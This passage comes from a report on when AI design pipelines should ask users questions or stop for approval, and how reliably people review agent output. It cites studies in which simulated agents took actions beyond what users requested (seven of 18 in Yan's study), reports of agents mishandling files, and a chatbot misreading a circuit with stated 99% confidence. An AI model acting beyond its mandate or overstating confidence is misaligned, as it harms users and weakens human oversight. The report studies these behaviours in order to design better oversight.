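The closest experiment to this kind of design question comes from text-to-CAD, in which a model turns a written description into a program that draws a three-dimensional part. *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ProCAD, a two-agent system. The first agent looks for missing or contradictory dimensions and asks about them in a single message. The second writes the drawing program from the corrected description. If a description omits the radius of an inner circle, the first agent asks for it, whereas models that simply follow the description tend to make one up.

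The test set had 2,469 descriptions. In about half of them, GPT-5-mini had removed a dimension or given one feature two conflicting values. It also answered the questions in place of a user. The table shows the distance between the surfaces of the generated and intended shapes (lower is better) and the share of programs that produced no valid part.

| Who asks and who draws | Mean error | Median error | No valid part |
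|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 draws | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 does both | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini asks, Claude draws | 9.98 | 0.14 | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B asks, Claude draws | 11.56 | 0.33 | 4.5% |
| ProCAD's trained agents do both | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

When the same model asked the questions and drew the parts, asking reduced the mean error by 60% and the share of invalid parts by two thirds. Yuan and colleagues' headline figure, a 79.9% reduction in mean error, compares ProCAD with the version in which Claude also asks questions, so it measures the benefit of their training rather than of asking.

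Claude's mean error was higher with the two weaker questioners than with no questions. Part of this may be an artefact, because the mean presumably covers only valid parts, so a system that fails less often may have more difficult shapes included in its mean. But a poor question can also do harm if the agent then rewrites a correct description incorrectly.

The experiment probably overstates how much questions would help on ordinary requests. Yuan and colleagues kept an altered description only if it made the drawing at least ten times less accurate, so every gap in the test mattered. They also assumed users can answer any clear question correctly.

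A smaller test used people instead of a simulated user. Annotators rewrote 100 descriptions to make them ambiguous, then answered the agents' questions. ProCAD's mean error was 1.28, compared with 9.72 when Claude asked the questions, but 12.2% of ProCAD's programs produced no valid part. The annotators had the original dimensions in front of them, which a person designing a new part would not have. The test also had no version without questions, so it doesn't show how much asking helped.

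### Questions a user can answer

Software offers more evidence, because tests can show whether a program works. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), coding agents received shortened versions of 500 real problem reports. GPT-4o played the user, answering from the full report or replying that it didn't have the information. Letting the agents ask questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% in relative terms. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

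For that comparison, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports. Strong encouragement reduced this to 18%, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Newer models may be better at noticing missing information, but checking the source field at each handover works even if they aren't.

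Asking more questions didn't necessarily produce more information. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per problem. Qwen asked roughly six, some of which the code could have answered, and got only slightly more information. A design agent should likewise read the brief and the datasheets before it interrupts the user.

A follow-up, *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), examined which questions are worth asking. The team trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for missing information that was likely to affect the result and that the user could provide. The same coding agent then attempted 250 tasks with incomplete instructions, using answers to questions from different models.

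| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the loss caused by the missing information, although the simulated user could answer only about 37% of them, or roughly one per task. The user could answer almost the same share of GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 needed two more questions per task to achieve a similar result.

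Users could usually answer questions about things they could see or do, such as which version of Python they had or what error message appeared, but seldom questions about the program's internal workings. Similarly, a user who isn't a power engineer could probably answer "What will it power?" about the converter, but not "What saturation margin should the inductor have?"

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the training reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm performance by filling the agent's context with useless material. Their figures only weakly support this. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of tasks with the same 34% share. The training change may have made the questions worse in some other way.

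These experiments measured whether the software worked and the shapes were accurate, mostly with simulated users who had the right answer available. They support asking about missing requirements before work starts. It is reasonable to infer, though the experiments didn't test it, that asking would also reduce wrong claims in an electronics pipeline, because making up a dimension is much the same mistake as making up a peak load.

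### The cost of interrupting

Questions asked before the work starts can't cover choices that arise later, so a pipeline may also need to stop during the work to ask the user. Each stop takes the user's time, but an error that goes unnoticed until the end can force the pipeline to repeat much of the work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled this trade-off. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing an image. The participants usually followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning. They then told the agent how to *correct* the first wrong step and waited while it *redid* that step and everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

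The model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time spent on this cycle. Suppose the user has verified the first *i* steps and the next check comes after step *j*. With slightly simplified notation, the expected time still to come is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V_{m-1}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
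| *c<sub>j</sub>* | Time the user takes to confirm the result after step *j* |
| *P<sub>ij</sub>* | Chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right, which is the product of their success rates |
| *V<sub>j</sub>* | Expected time remaining once the user has verified step *j*, with the best choice of later checks |
| *m* | Number of the first wrong step |
| *Q<sub>im</sub>* | Chance that step *m* is the first wrong one after step *i*: the success rates of the steps between them, multiplied together and then by the failure rate of step *m* |
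| *k* | A counter that runs through the steps in each sum |
| *d<sub>k</sub>* | Time the user takes to inspect step *k* during diagnosis |
| *f<sub>m</sub>* | Time the user takes to explain how to correct step *m* |
| *r<sub>k</sub>* | Time the agent takes to redo step *k* |

Confirming at step *j* always takes the user time *c<sub>j</sub>*. If every step since the last check is right, the task continues from step *j*. If step *m* is the first wrong one, the user inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. Only the steps before *m* now count as verified, so the expected time from there is *V<sub>m−1</sub>*.

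The formula leaves out the time for each step's first run, which is the same for every schedule. The correction time *f<sub>m</sub>* doesn't affect the choice either, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the check happens, so Zhou and colleagues drop it when they calculate the schedule.

### Five steps, worked backwards

The best checkpoint after step 2 depends on what happens in steps 3 to 5, so the calculation starts at the end. The user always checks after the last step, and the remaining time after that check is zero.

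In Zhou and colleagues' example, five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting or redoing a step each takes one unit of time. If the user has verified step 4, only step 5 is left. The user spends one unit confirming it. With a chance of 0.15 it is wrong, which costs one unit to inspect and one to redo, and then the user is back where they started:

$$V_4 = 1 + 0.15\,(1 + 1 + V_4), \qquad V_4 = \frac{1.3}{0.85} \approx 1.53$$

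After step 3, there are two choices. The pipeline can stop after step 4 and again after step 5, or it can run both steps before stopping. For the second choice, step 4 is the first wrong one with a chance of 0.15, and step 5 with a chance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275:

$$V_3 = 1 + 0.15\,(1 + 2 + V_3) + 0.1275\,(2 + 1 + V_4) \approx 2.39$$

Stopping after step 4 as well would take 3.06 units, so running both steps together is better. The same comparison for the earlier steps gives the full schedule:

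| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The pipeline should therefore stop for user confirmation after step 2 and again after step 5. The first check follows the two least reliable steps, and the other three can run without a check between them. If the user finds at the first check that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check should come after step 3 instead of step 5.

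This schedule takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking after every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. Some of the choices make little difference. Once the user has verified step 1, for example, checking after step 2 would take 5.50 units and checking after step 3 would take 5.48.

### What happened with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. Participants supervised each task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The error was in the same place in both cases.

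The model's checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred checking at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This supports checking requirements first in a design pipeline.

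However, all the runs in this comparison contained an error. Each participant also completed one error-free run, included only so that they wouldn't expect an error every time. On a run without errors, extra checks can only add time, so the average saving in normal use would be smaller than 13.54%.

The agents in the study were also unreliable by current standards. Their assumed success rates were 87.5% to 93% per step, which gives an agent about a one-in-three chance of completing a whole task correctly. In a separate simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, but only one at the end when reliability reached 99%. A schedule tuned to last year's models may interrupt users far too often today.

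In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the number of checks mattered more than their exact placement. The best of the schedules that placed checks at random took only slightly longer than the researchers' own schedule. But these simulations used the same success rate for every step within a task. When the researchers simulated a task with a cluster of unreliable steps, their model placed more checks among those steps.

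These tasks differ greatly from designing a converter. A shopping cart either contains the right item or it doesn't, while many inductors could be acceptable in a converter and some faults appear only at 36 V. The study measured time and preference, not how many errors remained in the finished work. The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they check, but the eight participants in the earlier study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model treats everything users approve as correct from then on, so if the user approves the 3 A by mistake, it gives no reason to check that value again.

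### People in published design pipelines

Published pipelines involve people at different points, and those people are usually expert engineers rather than ordinary users. Of four papers that describe the human role in some detail, only one includes measurements of the output before and after people intervened.

Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2025), mostly from the chipmaker Infineon, describe a pipeline for designing and verifying digital circuits in *Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!* Agents write the circuit code along with formal properties, which are statements about the circuit that software can try to prove. Critic agents review the work. If a problem remains unresolved after five rounds, the pipeline refers it to an engineer.

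On five test designs, the properties covered roughly 87% of the circuit on average before human intervention and 97% afterwards. The verification software found 52 cases in which a property failed, and none remained at the end. Engineers spent 30 to 55 minutes on each design, including the code and the properties.

These gains show that expert help improved the agents' output, but there was no control group. More rounds by the agents might have fixed some of the problems, and an engineer might have fixed them as quickly without the multi-agent pipeline. Besides confirming output, the engineers removed placeholder code, deleted redundant properties and gave the agents design advice, so the results provide little evidence about the value of an approval screen.

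Another weakness of escalation after failed attempts is that it starts only when the agents or their tools detect a problem. Once the 3 A peak is on the requirements list, nothing would prompt an agent to reject it, so the pipeline would never reach the fifth round. A scheduled checkpoint takes place whether or not a problem has been detected.

The pipeline in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) first writes a blueprint of a processor, and the engineer clarifies anything ambiguous or incomplete. Agents then generate and test each component. When a test fails, an agent proposes a fix and waits for the engineer's approval before trying it. After a set number of attempts, such as three, the engineer can edit the code directly.

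The early blueprints show why clarification matters. Some didn't formally define the processor's instructions, so different modules encoded the same instructions in different ways. Mohammed solved this by putting a single definition in the blueprint. Two processors passed their tests, and one also ran on a programmable chip. But the paper doesn't compare these results with those of a pipeline that had no engineer, so it can't show how much the approvals contributed.

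In *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design Framework* (Wang, Lo and colleagues, 2025), agents designed a small boat for monitoring water quality. People advised the agents on the order of steps in mechanical modelling and supplied electronics from a self-balancing car for reuse. People also had to adjust the settings of a turbulent-flow simulation until it produced a stable result. Wang and colleagues call this guidance crucial but didn't measure its effect. Choosing simulation settings takes specialist knowledge, so a design tool for ordinary users couldn't simply ask them to do it.

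### Two approvals for one document

*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes the most explicit approval process, in which an agent drafts software architecture documents at a large industrial company. If the agent lacks information, it has to leave a visible "TODO" marker instead of filling the gap with something plausible. An automated check looks for unfinished sections and for components missing from the company's catalogue.

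Two people must then approve the draft. The architect responsible for the document checks the diagrams and the reasons for each decision. The chief architect or the system's owner checks that the design fits the company's other systems. This division gives each reviewer a question they are qualified to answer. For the converter, the user could approve the requirements while a power engineer approves the circuit.

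Klatt and colleagues compared 13 agent-written documents with the earlier documents they were based on. The median quality score rose from 67% to 89%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the new documents before any human corrected them, so the increase is not evidence about the two approvals. The score measured structure and completeness, not whether the design decisions were right.

In an interview study, 13 practitioners each generated and reviewed a document, and nine identified or suspected at least one error. One document described the wrong component entirely. Eleven practitioners said that using such documents without human review would be unacceptable. However, one estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a document would take at least a day, although the agent had produced it in minutes.

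Several participants trusted the agent less when it had to infer something that wasn't in the company's records. Klatt and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating human review on those inferences. The converter's confirmation screen does this by asking about the assumed peak load but not the 12 V output.

### Where to stop in the converter pipeline

The first checkpoint belongs after the requirements stage. Zhou and colleagues' approach gives a rough idea of when this checkpoint saves time. Suppose each of the pipeline's four stages takes five minutes to rerun, and the user needs one minute to confirm a result or find the wrong requirement. If the only check is at the end, a wrong requirement takes 22 minutes to correct: one to find it, 20 to rerun the stages and one to confirm the new result. If there is also a check after the requirements stage, the same error takes seven minutes to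 correct.

The early check therefore takes one minute on every run and saves 15 minutes when the requirements are wrong. On these assumptions, it saves time overall if the requirements are wrong in more than one run in 15. It may be worth having even when errors are rarer, because the 3 A is much easier to see on a short list than in a finished design.

After that, the pipeline should stop only when it reaches a decision that belongs to the user. For example, if every suitable inductor is too tall for the enclosure, the user may have to choose between a larger enclosure and a switch that runs hotter. If an inductor fails a ratings check, the parts agent can choose another without asking the user.

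The pipeline should also stop for the user's confirmation before it orders any boards, however reliable it has become. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could have mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, and ordering a faulty board wastes money as well as time. The final confirmation screen should list whatever remains unverified, including the converter's emissions.

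## What users catch and what they approve by mistake

The checkpoint after the requirements stage shows the user the 3 A peak load and a question about what the converter will power. The user will correct the error only if they read that row and realise the figure has no basis. They could also skim past it, or change the 12 V output, which was correct. The closest experiment on both kinds of mistake used everyday errands, not technical design.

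### Six errands and 248 people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for an errand and then carried it out in a simulation, one action per step. Some of the 248 participants could edit the plan, some had to approve, correct or replace each action during execution, and others did both or neither. All participants did the same six errands, three of which began with a flawed plan, and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. The table shows the share of final results that were correct.

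| Errand | Starting plan | Fully automatic | User edits plan | User supervises execution | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
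| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency errand, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent turned each step into a single action, a rule the tutorial had explained, so it left one transaction out. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but few ended with a correct result. This was still the only flawed plan that editing improved.

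Editing made all three correct plans worse. Experts had rated them 5 out of 5, but the edited versions averaged between 4.3 and 4.8. The effect was clearest for the alarms, where correct results fell from 95% to 75% when participants edited the plan and left the execution to the agent.

Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants checked each action, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. Most were still wrong, although comparing an itinerary with a written request takes no special knowledge. Across all six errands, neither editing nor supervising made a significant difference to accuracy.

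Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Of those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never worked. Trust in the other two flawed plans was about as high or higher, but this is weaker evidence of misplaced trust because the agent often succeeded despite the flaws. It completed the card payment correctly 78% of the time without help. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

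Editing plans raised users' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising execution raised their effort. Approving a good plan didn't guarantee a good result. Of 717 runs with a perfect plan, 235 ended wrong, about half of them because the agent filled in a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount. Similarly, a user who confirms the converter's requirements hasn't checked the inductor.

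The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but those it made might be harder to notice. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model or with technical tasks.

### The break-even error rate

Whether a checkpoint helps depends on how many wrong claims the user fixes and how many correct ones the user spoils. Suppose a share *e* of the claims is wrong before the check. The user fixes a share *d* of the wrong claims and turns a share *h* of the correct ones into wrong ones. Afterwards, the wrong share is

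$$e' = e\,(1 - d) + (1 - e)\,h$$

The first term is the errors that the user missed, and the second is the errors that the user added. The check lowers the error rate only if *e* is above a break-even point:

$$e > \frac{h}{d + h}$$

Suppose a user fixes half of the wrong claims and spoils 3% of the correct ones. If 10% of the claims are wrong at the start, 7.7% are wrong after the check. If only 3% are wrong at the start, the check raises the figure to 4.4%, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. The check reduces errors only when more than about 5.7% (0.03/0.53) of the claims are wrong at the start.

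A checkpoint that worked well with last year's model could therefore do harm with this year's, even if the user is just as careful. The user may also fix a smaller share of the errors, since a better model probably makes fewer obvious ones. That would raise the break-even point while the model's error rate falls.

The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* did much worse than this invented user. If we use the currency errand to estimate *d* and the alarms to estimate *h*, both roughly, the break-even point would be 38% for participants who also supervised the execution and 68% for those who didn't. These figures are extreme because editing had its clearest effects on those two errands, but a 3% spoiling rate may still be optimistic when people can edit freely.

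Read-only approval lowers *h*. If the user can approve or reject a claim but not rewrite it, a correct claim that the user rejects goes back to the agent, which may well produce another correct one. Suppose the user rejects 50% of the wrong claims and 6% of the correct ones, and 10% of the agent's replacements are wrong. Then *d* is 0.45, *h* is 0.006, and the break-even point drops to 1.3%.

| Wrong before the check | After free editing | After approve-or-reject |
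|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| 3% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |

The replacements should also get better as models improve, which would lower the break-even point further. However, a user who knows the right answer can't simply type it in.

Each kind of claim needs its own break-even point, because *d* and *h* differ between them. For an assumed requirement such as the 3 A, perhaps half of the agent's guesses are wrong, and the user might fix 80% of those. If the user also spoils correct guesses at the same 3% rate, the share that are wrong falls from 50% to 11.5%. Most users would catch almost no wrong transistor part numbers, so letting them edit the part number could only do harm. The best design would let the user enter the load current but not the part number.

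### Approving out of habit

Most of the data on how carefully people approve requests comes from coding agents, because they often ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

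In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is large, and with *h* fixed at 3% it would raise the break-even point from 15% to about 38%. But someone who approves everything also spoils nothing, so in practice the checkpoint would become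 useless but not harmful.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but 3% of its requests to act. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound but not to the user's taste. Even so, the gap suggests that people read a plan more closely than a request to run one command, which favours a few checkpoints between stages over a prompt for every component.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted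 for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. Since people who knew about the risks didn't report more care, a warning at the top of the confirmation screen would probably achieve little.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at a research laboratory corrected faulty plans for a group of agents. As the sessions went on, they trusted the system's help more and checked its results less. When they grew tired, they accepted results that merely looked plausible. The study is small and gives no error rate for this decline in checking, but its participants knew the limits of language models well and normally checked their output.

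For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may just reflect fatigue. A pipeline shouldn't start skipping the requirements page, for example, because the user has accepted it unchanged ten times.

People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. If a blocked necessary action counts as a spoiled claim, these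 figures give a break-even point of about 9%. The sessions were short and each request described the action in plain language, which may explain why participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

Only 35% of users allowed the agent to add travel insurance, but 88% allowed it to call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked for a call. The call seemed helpful and cost nothing. The 3 A peak load has the same appeal because allowing for a higher load looks like prudent engineering.

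### Novices, experts and visible errors

Beginners can be good reviewers when the task is suitable. *InstructMesh* (2026) describes a tool for repairing AI-generated 3D models before printing. In a test of the tool, 12 people with no 3D modelling experience inspected five flawed objects. They found 90.4% of the flaws, and an independent expert judged that 89.7% of the flaws had been repaired successfully. In 7.1% of cases, a participant thought a flaw was fixed but the expert disagreed.

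These conditions were favourable because the participants knew they were looking for flaws, every object had at least one, and most flaws were visible, such as a missing opening. Participants did worst on flaws in how the surfaces connected. Because every object was flawed, the study can't show how often beginners would "repair" something that was already right.

Many design errors don't appear in the first picture. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on computer-aided design. A generated part may match the intended shape, then lose required features when someone changes a dimension. A beginner who compares two pictures would approve the part, while an experienced designer would probably test it by changing a dimension. The 33 µH inductor is a similar error, because the converter works at 24 V and exceeds its ripple limit only when the input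 voltage rises.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this difference among 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. Experts more often divided the task, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated the work and reviewed the output superficially. The experts' habits had a drawback, though, because people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to complete less of the task.

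A novice may turn to a chatbot for help with the review. In *Chat Debugging* (2026), students used ChatGPT to find faults in analog circuits, and almost all of its factual errors came after it analysed a photo of the board. In one case, it misread the connections but gave its confidence as 99%, then repeated the mistake with even higher confidence after a second photo. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) describes novices debugging machine-learning code who started with a wrong idea of the fault, asked ChatGPT poor questions and followed its irrelevant advice.

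*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that students detected problems in requirements less accurately with ChatGPT than without it, and saved no time. In this controlled experiment, 34 engineering students inspected two lists of about 40 requirements each, one with ChatGPT and one without. Around half the requirements in each list contained a problem, such as a vague word or a number that contradicted another. Students who used ChatGPT in the first session also improved less by the second. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A current model would give better advice, but students would still need to recognise when it was wrong.

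Working engineers seem more careful with code, though not always with facts. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reports a survey in which most software engineers rejected deploying a model's code without review, but many consulted a model before the documentation or a colleague. If a user checks the pipeline's voltage limit by asking a chatbot, the approval depends partly on another model's answer, which may contain the same error.

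Experts also miss plausible mistakes. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They detected 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they seemed to recognise that the AI was wrong. Teaching ratings are far less exact than component values, but the pattern probably carries over to technical design, where 33 µH in place of 44 µH is not a glaring error.

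### Remedies and their measured effects

Adding an explanation is a weak safeguard against mistaken approval. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people accept more wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

Evidence beside a claim should therefore make the check almost effortless. Su and colleagues' unaided model chose a 28 V controller for a 36 V input. A row with "chip's limit: 28 V" next to "your input: up to 36 V" would let a user with no training see the problem, while a paragraph on the chip's efficiency and popularity would make the choice more convincing. For the inductor, the row could show a ripple current of 0.8 A at 36 V beside the 0.6 A limit. A program that can produce these rows can also reject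 the part automatically, so the display is most useful where the comparison needs human judgement.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files, so even a careful reader couldn't have judged it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. This correlation may exist because careful people inspect more of everything.

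Users can also commit to an answer before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this kind of intervention reduces the acceptance of wrong advice more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. However, three versions of it failed to reduce bias among 373 participants judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

The converter's confirmation screen could use this approach simply by hiding the 3 A figure until the user has answered the question about the load. A reply such as "an LED strip, never more than 2 A" would then expose the conflict. The approach suits requirements because users know them, but users asked to predict the inductance would only guess.

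The evidence for asking users fewer questions is mixed. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that long series of requests make people careless. But Yan tested two ways of reducing requests, and neither made people more careful. In one, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% among people who saw all 18 requests.

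In the other, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They set most rules to "ask me", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have given them a sense of security. With only 18 actions, there was also little fatigue to relieve, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. Counting the time spent setting the rules, participants didn't reliably save time either, although Yan expects savings to build up over more actions. Pipeline designers can't assume that users who get fewer requests will consider each one more carefully.

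Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey require additional human review for high-risk changes, though the survey didn't measure whether it removes errors. By the break-even formula, if the first reviewer's edits lower the error rate from 10% to 7.7%, a second reviewer with the same *d* and *h* would lower it to 6.6%, and a third to 6.1%. Adding more reviewers would never bring the rate below the break-even point of 5.7%, because near that point each reviewer adds almost as many errors as they remove.

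A second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge from the first and should raise objections instead of rewriting the design. King and colleagues suggest a similar division for their schematic tool, in which people from other fields describe the device they want and people who know hardware inspect, correct and accept the circuit. The reviewer should also form an opinion before seeing anyone else's. Zou and colleagues hid the software's verdicts from the circuit-board designer who judged their generated schematics, so deference can't explain why the two agreed closely over 300 designs. This agreement doesn't measure the designer's own error rate, because the study treated the designer's verdicts as correct.

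An AI-written review is a poor substitute for that person. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had redirected their attention, and a list of small remarks about the converter's documentation could similarly draw an engineer's attention away from the inductor.

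### Who answers for an approved error

If the user approves the finished converter and the controller fails at 36 V because that exceeds the chip's voltage limit, the tool's maker can point to the record that a person accepted the design. The user can reply that nobody outside the field could have spotted the fault. No experiment seems to have measured how often a confirmation step shifts blame this way.

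Toolmakers leave the final check to people. *SchGen* (2026), a paper on a system that generates schematics, states that the designs need review by qualified engineers and electrical testing before anyone builds or uses them. This is reasonable advice for an engineering company, but a hobbyist may not know a qualified engineer. In the same article that reports a 13.6% detection rate, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. People may well check more carefully when their own system is at risk, but the experiment didn't test that.

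A confirmation should cover only what the user could judge from the screen. For the converter, that means the load and the budget, but not the circuit. The pipeline should store each answer with the question, value and evidence shown to the user. If a fault appears later, the team can tell whether the user ignored a clear warning or never received one. Such records seem uncommon, as only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

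The documentation should keep the same distinction. If the user confirmed a maximum load of 2 A, it can cite the user as the source for that figure. The entry for compliance with an emissions standard has to remain "untested" even after the user approves the design, because approval is not evidence that the converter meets the standard.

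## Measuring whether the pipeline reduced wrong claims

A team can find out which parts of its pipeline reduce wrong claims by running it with each part switched on and off. With three parts (several agents, outside checks and user confirmation), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions to compare.

### Eight versions of one pipeline

The table gives invented results for such a test, as the share of claims that are wrong in the finished designs.

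| | Neither | User confirmation only | Outside checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20% | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| Several agents | 22% | 19% | 8% | 5% |

The effect of a part is the average share of wrong claims in the four versions that have it minus the average in the four that don't. Here, outside checks lower the share by 12.5 points, and user confirmation lowers it by 3. Using several agents raises it by half a point on average, but the effect depends on outside checks. Several agents add 2 points without those checks and remove 1 point with them. Statisticians call this dependence an *interaction*.

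If the team had compared only a single unchecked agent with the full pipeline, it would have seen a fall from 20% to 5% and might have credited the agents, which contributed almost nothing. Su and colleagues compared a full workflow with a single prompt, so their comparison doesn't show which part of the workflow caused any change.

*Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of this kind on 45 engineering tasks that need the simulation program MATLAB. The system was run with and without two parts, one that monitors a simulation while it runs and repairs errors, and one that compares the result with the requirements and changes the plan. GPT-5.2 scored 51.5 out of 100 with neither part, 56.5 with replanning, 65.0 with monitoring and 70.6 with both. Monitoring therefore added about 14 points and replanning about 5,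 whether or not the other part was present. The model scored 48.0 without any tools, and comparing only that score with the full system's would have shown a gain of 22.6 points but not how much each part contributed.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Every version should use the same language model, tools and token budget. In the versions without outside checks, the agents can still search the catalogue and use a calculator, but no program tests their output at the handovers. Removing the tools as well would change two things at once.

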